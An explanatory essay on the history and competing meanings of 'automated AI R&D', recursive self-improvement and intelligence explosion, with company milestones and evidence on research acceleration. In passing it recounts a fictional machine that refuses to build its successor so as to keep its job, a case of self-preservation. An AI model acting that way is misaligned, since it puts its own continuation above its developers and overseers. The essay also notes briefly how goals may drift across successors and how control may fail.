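# "Automated AI R&amp;D": the history, variants and competing senses of the term

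## Where did the idea of AI doing AI research come from?

Automated AI R&D is the use of AI to do the research and development that produces better AI. People use the phrase for a practice already under way inside AI companies, for a future point when the work could continue without human researchers, and for the runaway progress that some forecasters expect after that point. The idea is much older than the practice. The British statistician I. J. Good published the classic version in 1965, and most writing on the subject still builds on his argument.

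### What the work consists of

AI R&D covers everything that goes into developing and improving AI systems, including research on making them safe and secure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four stages, roughly following a breakdown Owen published in 2024.

Researchers first think of ideas to try, such as a technique that might raise performance or a possible cause of some odd behaviour, and decide which ones deserve the time. Next they design experiments, which mostly means writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. Then they run the experiments. This can be as simple as starting the program, but for a large training run, researchers spread the work over many machines, watch for signs of failure, and intervene during the run, often by rule of thumb. Last, they analyse the results and use them to come up with new ideas.

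AI has spread unevenly across these stages. Chan and colleagues found that coding tools were widely used, but found little data on how well AI troubleshoots training runs. They also cite an early experiment on choosing research ideas, in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would score better on benchmarks and in some cases outperformed human experts.

They use "AI R&D automation" for the use of AI in any part of this pipeline, which ranges from a researcher asking a model for hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers carrying out all four stages. The tasks may also change as AI takes on more, with people spending more of their time checking that the experiments make sense.

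### Good's argument

Good had no such pipeline in mind. For him the researcher was a single machine and the research was the design of machines.

Alan Turing had already suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) places this remark at the start of this line of thought. Turing's machines would get there by learning. In a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) added another mechanism, supposing that a capable enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, could design a better one. An "explosion" would then "clearly occur", and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. He expected the change to come quickly, because he doubted that a mechanical brain would be much use until it was close to some critical size.

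The famous statement is in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a monograph he had first drafted by April 1963. The argument fills one short paragraph. Taken apart, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
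3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

People who quote the paragraph tend to drop the proviso about docility, as a writer for Gizmodo complained. Without it, Good sounds more optimistic than he was. In the 1959 lecture he had said that the explosion might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and he thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

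The first three steps of Good's argument are close to true by definition, since a machine that is better than everyone at everything is also better at designing machines. But they don't show that people can build such a machine. Good touched on this in his reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, it seemed "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He gave no reason for that figure. He also thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century.

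The larger gap is at step four. If each machine designs a better one, but each improvement is half the size of the one before, the gains run 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and their sum never exceeds 2. Machines could then keep improving forever without an explosion. Good's "unquestionably" depends on an unstated assumption that the gains hold up, and he doesn't say how long each generation takes.

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at everything, but steps three and four of his argument depend only on its skill at designing machines. A machine with only that skill could start the same loop. Good didn't draw this conclusion (he thought a command of ordinary language would be essential), but it is the reason to single out AI research among all the jobs that AI might take over.

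Good considered one way the loop could stall. In a science fiction story he had read, a machine refused to design a better one because it didn't want to lose its job. He didn't think this was a great difficulty, because the machine could "gradually improve itself out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. Thirty-odd years later, a machine improving itself had become the main picture of the loop.

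### Seed AI and recursive self-improvement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, was the person most responsible for the change. In September 1998 Yudkowsky (1998) announced a half-finished document on a mailing list, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which had a section headed "Seed AIs". The following year Yudkowsky (1999) told a correspondent that he had invented the term, and defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. The Alignment Forum's *Seed AI* entry also credits him with coining the term.

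*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) contains his fuller account. Its date causes some confusion because the text began to circulate in 2002 but did not appear in a book until five years later (Yudkowsky, 2007). Houston (2002) was already quoting passages from it on a mailing list on 8 April 2002, and Yudkowsky announced on 21 April that the draft was online.

There he describes a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". He contrasts recursive self-improvement with evolution. Natural selection has no foresight. It can accumulate a thousand separate small improvements, but it can hardly ever make two changes that help together and do harm apart, so it never reorganises what it has built. Evolution produced the human brain, and humans cannot reprogram their own neurons. A seed AI would redesign itself,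 using the intelligence it had at each stage to build the next, and would get better at this each time. Yudkowsky considers an optimising compiler, which makes other programs run faster, only a tiny step in this direction, because the faster program is no better organised than the slow one.

He admitted that a chicken-and-egg problem limits how much an AI's intelligence can help build that AI in the early stages. A weak system could work only on small parts of itself, against clear performance measures that the programmers supplied. "True" recursive self-improvement would have to wait until the system had general intelligence and a good grasp of its own design.

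Still, the picture is of one system and one body of code, and it kept that form for a long time. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) treated the subject as a branch of computer science, surveying types of self-improving programs and their computational limits.

### A question about rates

None of this closed the gap in Good's fourth step. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise the "proportionality thesis". As reproduced in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2026), it holds that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". Suppose every machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 25 generations, the latest machine is more than ten times as intelligent as the first,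 and the series has no ceiling. The thesis would therefore fill the gap in Good's argument if it is true and if intelligence can be measured in percentages. It would still leave open how long each generation takes, which could be a week or a decade.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated the size and speed of the gains as the whole question. He opened by quoting Good's paragraph, minus the docility clause, and observed that many people had since come to doubt what Good called "unquestionable". He proposed that they ask instead about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intellectual work an AI can do after it puts the results of its earlier work into more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms.

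To show why the answer matters, he described the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, though he denied that he was arguing by analogy. A chain reaction in a uranium pile depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. The Chicago pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled only every two minutes because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. The prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, gave a *k* of only 0.9946. If they alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. So it matters how quickly the returns feed back into the process, as well as whether *k* exceeds 1.

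Yudkowsky set out three cases for AI.

In the "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. Many computing problems demand exponentially more work for each equal step in performance, so an amount of work *w* yields a return of only log(*w*). Reinvesting that return gives log(*w* + log(*w*)), and so on. With *w* at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first return is about 6.908, the next about 6.915, and the one after that is larger by less than a hundred-thousandth. The process has effectively stopped. (The sum treats each return as a small addition to the original stock of work. If better algorithms multiplied the stock instead, the series need not settle down like this.)

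In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, *k* is slightly above 1. The world economy already behaves this way, since people reinvest discoveries and growth has stayed roughly exponential. AI systems add to this growth, each contributing only a small share, and it speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson.

The "intelligence explosion" proper needs a prompt *k* well above 1. On this point he cited human evolution. If brains had become exponentially harder to improve, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not. He added that people have never been able to use the gains from farming or science to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to make equivalent improvements to itself, at first without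 waiting for new chip factories.

Yudkowsky defended the idea of an intelligence explosion. The evolutionary evidence for it is thin, because the time natural selection took to produce a brain is weak evidence of how much work the next improvement will take an engineer. He called his own short version of the evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified". His more lasting contribution was to demand that each side write down its curve of returns, so that the curves could be tested against the historical record.

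Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined Yudkowsky's term with Good's. In the passage that Cunningham reproduces, an early version of an AI "could design an improved version of itself", and this "recursive self-improvement", as Yudkowsky had called it, might continue long enough to cause Good's "intelligence explosion". Bostrom's wording also allows for a series of successors, whereas Yudkowsky had stressed a program that edits its own code.

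### From one program to a workforce

In 2008, Hanson proposed an alternative to the lone self-editing program as an objection. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. Hanson asked readers whether they would invest in an imaginary firm called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. The firm sells almost nothing. It keeps the improvements to itself and uses them to make its own tool developers more productive, repeating the cycle until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries.

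Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart's work had been something like a test of this idea. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson argued that a few key insights are rarely enough to make a tool effective. It also takes thousands of small ones, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He doubted that a small team of AI minds, or a single one, would be an exception.

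Yudkowsky's answer rested largely on what he called "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but did not change their brains. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post of 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky argued that a process good at developing other processes should, when applied to itself, either flatline or "FOOM", his word for a sudden runaway. He thought progress at anything like a human pace was very unlikely.

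Neither man persuaded the other. An AI company that gives its researchers AI tools to build the next AI looks much more like UberTool, the company in Hanson's thought experiment, than like a seed AI, although UberTool had no tools that could do its developers' jobs.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, took that step on 10 August 2021 in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (Karnofsky, 2021). He described AI that could automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, and called it PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA could be a single system or a collection of systems.

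Karnofsky describes the collection in most detail, and it resembles a research institute. Some AIs write papers, while others design or criticise blueprints and manufacturing processes. Developers train "judge" AIs to spot errors or test for originality, then use the judges to train better writers. "Manager" AIs hand out the work. Karnofsky expected many separate products, each earning its own revenue, to grow in combined ability until some set of them could do everything in science and technology that had formerly required a person. He did not particularly expect anyone to build all this as one deliberate project.

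In Karnofsky's account, explosive progress comes from a growing number of workers. Human minds are scarce and the population grows slowly, which holds innovation back. AI systems can copy themselves, so more ideas lead to more systems, which produce more ideas. A PASTA system might also alter its own "mind", which might or might not lead to recursive self-improvement, but Karnofsky thinks systems that were only as good as people at making more PASTA could produce explosive progress without it.

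Machine learning probably contributed to this change in how people pictured AI improving itself. Yudkowsky's seed AI had to understand its own code. Karnofsky was writing about neural networks, which consist mostly of a vast set of numbers that nobody knows how to read. Such a system has no obvious way to improve itself by inspecting its own contents. It would have to work as human researchers do, by thinking of a change, training a model with it, and seeing what happens.

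PASTA is broader than automated AI R&D, since it covers chemistry and factory design as much as machine learning. Automated AI R&D, as the term is now used, covers only the part of PASTA that feeds back on itself, the search for better AI.

### Which words lasted

Nobody is documented as having coined "automating AI R&D", and as a plain description it may not have a coiner. The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek came close in 2023 with "automating R&D (so that machines can self-improve)". In the passages Cunningham collects, the words "AI R&D Automation" first appear together in 2025, in the name Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave to systems that can do this work (ASARA for short). Owen's breakdown of the stages shows that people were already studying the subject by 2024.

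Cunningham went through 28 publications, from Good's to several from 2026, and charted which terms later writers took up. Most appear only once. The exceptions are "intelligence explosion", "singularity", "recursive self-improvement", "explosive growth" and, more recently, "software intelligence explosion", ASARA and "superhuman AI researcher". PASTA, the proportionality thesis and returns on cognitive reinvestment were not taken up, although people still argue about the last two under other names.

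Some of the recent terms may not be widely shared. In the passages Cunningham quotes, ASARA appears in a paper by Eth and Davidson and then in a second paper that Davidson also co-wrote, and "superhuman AI researcher" appears in two publications with the same lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. Such reuse is weaker evidence of a shared vocabulary than adoption by unconnected writers would be. "Software intelligence explosion" has spread further, since Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill adopted it independently of the pair who used it first. "Recursive self-improvement" has spread the most, though it now often means any process in which AI systems build better successors.

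Two dates in Cunningham's survey need correcting. He lists Yudkowsky's definition of seed AI under 2007, but the draft was online by 2002. He also dates issue 455 of *Import AI*, the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, to May 2025. It appeared in May 2026, so Clark's phrase "no-human-involed AI R&D" came after ASARA.

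## How do the related terms differ?

Much of the confusion over these terms comes from using the name of one kind of thing for another. AI R&D automation is an activity, and an automated AI researcher is a system that takes part in it. "Superhuman AI researcher" describes a level of ability that such a system might reach, and an intelligence explosion is something that might happen afterwards. A company can automate much of its AI R&D without having a superhuman AI researcher, and it could build one without setting off an intelligence explosion.

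### The activity and the systems that do it

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "AI R&D automation" much as Chan and colleagues do. Its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 defines the term as the growing delegation of research work to AI, though people still set the priorities. Since automation comes in degrees, the useful question about any company is how much of its AI R&D it has automated.

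The names for systems are mostly job titles. In October 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, set a target of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, according to *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025). Harvey took the second to mean an AI that could handle entire research projects on its own. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* quotes Altman's phrase as a "true automated AI researcher" and gives the date as March 2028.

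OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had met the first target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition is modest because somebody else has to choose the task and define it well. OpenAI doesn't state what success rate it counted as meeting the target. It reports that people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. That fits "under human direction", but the word "automated" might suggest less human involvement.

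OpenAI says the automated AI researcher would also "work under human supervision" to advance both deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. According to Fortune (2026), the researcher could set its own research questions, which is its clearest difference from the intern. None of these descriptions specifies how good or fast it must be compared with human researchers, or how many copies the company must be able to run, so a system about as able as an ordinary member of staff might qualify.

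ASARA is a stricter idea. Eth and Davidson use the term for a system that can substitute for any remote R&D worker at a leading AI company, so a system would not qualify if even one of those jobs still needed a person. Later in 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a different test for the term, which Cunningham quotes. Under this test, AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. A company with 1,000 researchers would then have 30,000 AIs, in theory doing the thinking of 900,000 people.

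The earlier definition contains no such number. If a company's AI could do every remote job but the company had only enough chips to run a few hundred copies, it would arguably have ASARA under the earlier definition but not under the later one. Also, 900,000 researchers' worth of thinking would not produce 900 times the progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the "stepping-on-toes" effect that economists build into models of research, in which doubling the number of researchers working at once less than doubles their output because they duplicate work and have to coordinate.

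### The milestones

Kokotajlo and colleagues published AI 2027, a scenario with supporting forecasts, in April 2025. Its *Takeoff Forecast* defines successive levels of AI ability. A superhuman coder can do the best human coder's work on AI research tasks, but faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for the best human AI researcher's whole job.

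The superintelligent AI researcher comes next and is "vastly better" than the best people at AI research. The forecasters quantify "vastly" by making the step up from the superhuman AI researcher twice as large as the gap between that system and an automated version of the median researcher at a leading company. On a scale of research ability where the median researcher scored 50 and the superhuman one 60, the superintelligent one would score 80. No such scale exists, so the definition gives a rough size and can't be used as a test. Artificial superintelligence, the highest level, is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task, not only AI research.

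"Faster" and "many copies" are imprecise. For the coder, AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* specifies that the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers. The *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, did something similar for the researcher. As Cunningham quotes it, the new definition requires a superhuman AI researcher to do the best human's job 30 times faster and with 30 times more agents, and to have enough breadth to do the same, on average, for other top researchers with complementary skills. A system that worked at twice the speed of the best human researcher and was cheap to copy could have met the April definition but would fail the December one.

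So forecasts made in April and December have different targets, and any change in the date may be partly due to the change in wording. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas, was 2047 or 2116 depending on the definition.

Davidson and Houlden's ASARA uses the same two figures of 30 as the December milestone, but it is easier to reach. Its AIs need only match the existing staff, who vary in ability, whereas every copy of a superhuman AI researcher must work as well as the best of them.

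All these milestones are also harder to reach than they sound, because a system has to meet the standard even on the tasks it does worst. A commenter in *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* points out that a superhuman coder must beat all research engineers at all pure engineering tasks, including whichever task would otherwise hold up the rest. On this reading, an AI that was far better than people at 95% of coding tasks could write nearly all of a company's code and still not be a superhuman coder.

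### The explosions

A software intelligence explosion is a process in which, in Eth and Davidson's account, AI becomes dramatically more capable through software improvements alone. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill describe its rate as roughly several years of AI progress in a single year. ASARA is the system proposed to trigger this process. Eth and Davidson call the link between the two a hypothesis, so using "ASARA" to mean the explosion itself assumes the hypothesis is true.

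Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett call much the same scenario a "software-only singularity". Strictly, "singularity" is a stronger word. In mathematics it means that a curve heads to infinity at a finite date, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can be faster than exponential without doing so. Suppose that capability *A* grows at the rate *A* log *A* and starts at 10. After one unit of time it is about 523 and after two it is about 24 million, yet it is still finite at every later date. (Few people, if any, expect a literal infinity. They expect the equation to stop describing reality before then.)

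The same paper criticises the word "intelligence". Several recent models measure how efficiently AI systems use computing power, so growth in these models means that a given stock of chips can run more AI workers. The paper calls this "a labour explosion". The modelled workers become more numerous but not cleverer, though real ones might become both.

"Explosive growth", by contrast, usually refers to the whole economy. In 2021, Davidson set the threshold at growth in world output of more than 30% a year. The economist William Nordhaus used "Singularity" for economic growth above 20% a year. AI could improve very quickly inside a few companies for some time before measured growth reached either rate.

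| Kind | Term | Source | Date | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | AI R&D automation | AISI | November 2026 | Growing delegation of AI research work to AI |
| System | Research intern | OpenAI | September 2026 | Does well-defined research tasks under human direction, some of them worth a few days of skilled work |
| System | Automated AI researcher | OpenAI | September 2026 | Advances deep learning and alignment under human supervision |
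| System | ASARA | Eth and Davidson | 2025 | Can substitute for any remote R&D worker at a leading AI company |
| System | ASARA | Davidson and Houlden | 2025 | Can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs at 30 times human speed |
| Milestone | Superhuman coder | AI 2027 | April 2025 | Matches the best human coder on AI research tasks; faster and cheap to copy |
| Milestone | Superhuman AI researcher | AI 2027 | April 2025 | Matches the best human AI researcher; faster and cheap to copy |
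| Milestone | Superhuman AI researcher | AI Futures Project | December 2025 | The same job at 30 times the speed, with 30 times as many agents and a range of expertise |
| Milestone | Superintelligent AI researcher | AI 2027 | April 2025 | Vastly better than the best human AI researchers |
| Process | Software intelligence explosion | Eth and Davidson | 2025 | AI becomes dramatically more capable through software improvements alone |
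| Process | Recursive self-improvement | AISI | November 2026 | AI R&D with no need for human intervention |

### The dispute over "recursive self-improvement"

Many people would reject the last row of the table. They disagree about what the AI has to improve, how much of the work people may still do, and whether the gains have to build on one another.

Yudkowsky envisaged a self-improving AI that would rewrite its own code. An automated researcher would mostly curate data, tune settings and improve training tasks, often to produce a different model. Critics of the looser usage think this difference matters because Yudkowsky's case for a sudden runaway rested on direct self-rewriting. Each round of improvement takes longer if the AI has to train and test a successor. The AI may also fail to pass on its goals, for the same reasons that human developers struggle to instil theirs, whereas an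 AI that understood its own code might know how to preserve its goals.

*What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, a forum post, distinguishes "easy RSI", in which AIs replace human AI researchers, from "hard RSI", in which an AI changes its own design while keeping all its memories and goals. The writer suspects that hard RSI may be impossible with neural networks, and argues that it would carry no danger of misalignment. That conclusion follows from the definition, which assumes that the AI keeps its goals. An AI that tried to redesign itself might well damage them. A commenter replied that there is a continuum, since some people already count Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, as an early and partial case because it writes most of the code used to improve it.

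The term "recursive self-improvement" is sometimes used for things that have little to do with AI research. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Axios that Google was looking into models that keep learning "out in the wild" after their training ends. Axios called this recursive self-improvement and compared it with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. But AlphaZero got better at chess by playing against itself, using a fixed learning method designed by people. The same article covered *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on the automation of AI R&D. Learning after training and doing AI research are separate abilities, and a model could have either without the other. Turing Post points out a similar confusion about "self-improving" agents, most of which improve their prompts, tools and memory but not the process of building models.

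AI companies argue more about the role of people than about self-rewriting. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (June 2026), reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor "fully autonomously". They add that "we are not there yet". Scientific American reported this as AI building its successors "with little human input". A laboratory where ten people chose the research directions and AI did the rest might pass this looser test but would fail Anthropic's.

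Clark also used "recursive self-improvement" more loosely that month. In issue 460 of his newsletter, as quoted by Cunningham, he distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which an AI can autonomously design its successor, from a "prosaic" one, "a compounding speedup of the productivity of the AI labs themselves". The prosaic version closely resembles the second of three futures in Favaro and Clark's Anthropic piece, in which efficiency gains compound while people continue to set directions and judge results. In that piece, however, Favaro and Clark treat this future as falling short of recursive self-improvement.

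OpenAI treats recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a matter of degree. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from June 2026, quotes the company as seeing "early signs" of it in current systems. By September OpenAI wrote of "progress toward RSI" and said it did not yet know how to get safely to "full RSI". Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for what OpenAI calls "full RSI".

A third group of definitions focuses mainly on a feedback loop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* requires an AI to improve its own design, training or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, and then to use the improved version to make further improvements. People may take part, but a single speed-up wouldn't count.

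The argument for a wide meaning is that the loop exists, and may matter, long before people stop taking part in it. In a research note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two researchers write that they care about recursive self-improvement because they want to know whether to expect AI capabilities to grow faster. That could happen while people are still doing some of the work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term "very inclusively", for cases ranging from humans doing almost everything to AI doing everything, and it includes gains that soon fizzle out. An advantage of this usage is that a writer can say recursive self-improvement is under way and still ask whether it will have much effect.

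"Recursive self-improvement" is now used so broadly that the phrase conveys little. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that a kind of it has been going on for years, because people use one generation of models to write code for the next. If so, an announcement that it has begun is not news. Yet the phrase still causes the alarm that belongs to the narrow sense, fully autonomous self-improvement, which Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, calls probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity" in the same article. The wide sense is also useful to anyone with something to sell. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes a technology analyst who noticed that the latest very large seed rounds had gone to start-ups focused on the trend.

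AISI avoids most of this by using one term for the part of the work that AI does and another for the point where AI needs no people. However, "recursive" could still be misleading, since full automation need not compound and a laboratory without people could produce smaller and smaller improvements. AI that needs no people may also still work with them, as a company might require human approval for every training run long after its AI could manage alone. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* proposes dropping "self" from "recursive self-improvement" because the process today is a system of specialised tools and the researchers who direct them, not a single entity modifying itself. "Recursive improvement" describes current practice better, but it has not displaced the older phrase.

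### What people wrongly infer

In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* ran an article headlined "Intelligence explosion". It reported that Anthropic saw early signs of AI speeding up AI research, and called that recursive self-improvement. It also gave Clark's estimate of a greater than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. These are three separate things, though a reader could take them for one event. The early signs concern the present, Clark's estimate concerns a future system, and "intelligence explosion" is Good's term for what might follow such a system.

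The most common mistake is to conclude that an intelligence explosion has begun because AI writes most of the code. If coding takes up 40% of the time a research project needs and AI cuts this to nothing, the project takes 60% as long, so research goes about 1.7 times as fast. Better coding can't speed it up further if running experiments and judging results take as long as before. Anthropic, where Claude wrote more than 80% of newly merged code by May 2026, found that human code review had become a new bottleneck. A laboratory that stays 1.7 times as fast has made a one-time gain, whereas in an explosion each improvement in AI would have to lead to enough further improvement for progress to keep accelerating.

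Counts of AI labour can be misread in a similar way. OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in August 2026, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The job titles can also mislead. Human interns who do well often become researchers, so an AI "intern" that arrived on schedule makes the "researcher" sound like the next promotion. But a researcher must be able to choose the questions, and OpenAI reports that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what its agents produced.

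People also make the opposite leap, concluding that little is happening because there has been no explosion. *RSI Is the New AGI* calls recursive self-improvement "distant", but it uses the term to mean agents that manage the entire endeavour without human direction. OpenAI's "early signs" refer to something weaker, so the two claims are consistent. Partial automation can cause trouble even without an explosion. AISI warns that faster progress could outpace efforts to measure what AI systems can do, assess the risks, and develop and test safeguards.

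## When does AI research count as automated?

Automation is a matter of degree, so calling AI research "automated" requires a cut-off. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, has proposed one of the more precise ones. She counts AI R&D as fully automated if firing all the technical staff at the leading AI company would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. She calls the figure "pretty arbitrary", and a different one would give a stricter or looser milestone.

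In April 2026 Cotra placed this definition on a longer scale. She observes that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy would still cut its output by 100%. Farms have far more machines than they did in the year 1000, but without people those machines would sit idle. AI research reaches "adequacy" when removing the humans would first cut output by less than 100%, so that AIs could make some progress alone, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when losing the AIs would slow progress more than losing the humans. It reaches "supremacy" when removing the humans would raise output, as in chess, where human help now only makes a computer play worse.

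Cotra intends the 25% line to fall somewhat beyond parity. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use a parity test for coding alone. They define the leading company as having an "Automated Coder" when it would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.

Cotra thought in April that AI research had probably not reached adequacy. She expected that teams of agents left to themselves would get "catastrophically stuck" and that progress would stop within weeks. But she was not sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing bad code might still advance the field a little over several years. Nobody is likely to know at the time that AI research has reached adequacy, because no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely do it.

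Jack Clark's test is whether an AI could build its own successor with no human involved. Cotra's definition allows for a company where people still make a useful difference, but Clark's test can be easier to meet because it sets no minimum speed. An AI that took five years to produce a slightly better model would pass, although a company that depended on it would fall far short of the 25% line. On Cotra's scale, Clark's test is closer to adequacy, with the added requirement that the AI finish a whole model.

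### A worked example

A hypothetical laboratory progresses at a rate of 100 with its people and AIs working together, 50 without its AIs, and 0 without its people (all figures are invented). AI has doubled the laboratory's speed, yet the laboratory fails even the test of adequacy. Raising the rate it achieves without people would take it through the other stages.

| Stage reached (invented figures) | People and AIs | Without its AIs | Without its people |
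|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Adequacy | 100 | 50 | 5 |
| Parity | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| Cotra's 25% line | 100 | 50 | 80 |
| Supremacy | 100 | 50 | 110 |

AI doubles the laboratory's speed in every row, so a measured speed-up can't show by itself which stage a laboratory has reached.

The order of the stages isn't fixed either. Suppose the laboratory progresses at a rate of 100 with both people and AIs, but would progress at only 20 without AIs. A rate of 30 without people would then be enough for parity, even though losing the people would slow its progress by 70%. If the rates were instead 90 without AIs and 80 without people, the laboratory would pass Cotra's 25% test but fail parity. That might happen if it had so few chips for experiments that either workforce alone could keep them busy.

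### What the evidence measures

The most familiar figures measure output. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude was writing over 80% of merged code and that the typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. The company called the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines regardless of quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to infer research output from code output. The standard economic models he used all imply that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that code is no wordier than before 2025 and each line is as good. Some of his colleagues disagree with the modelling. The assumption about wordiness matters a great deal, since code now takes little effort to produce and engineers have less reason to keep it short.

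In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams. The median answer was that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as they would without any AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI altogether if its technical staff could instead work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. It calls a gain that large very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, from shortly before the Mythos announcement, estimates that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.6 times.

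Other tests show what Claude can do once a person has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. In a larger project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

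Anthropic has less evidence about research judgement. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, then asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The test is more useful for comparing models, and Anthropic's best model of November 2025 scored 51%.

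For acceleration, the main source is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). About two and a half full-time-equivalent METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They interviewed around fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, but Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR did not try those models itself.

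METR bases its public case on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That interval understates the uncertainty because it accounts only for error in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

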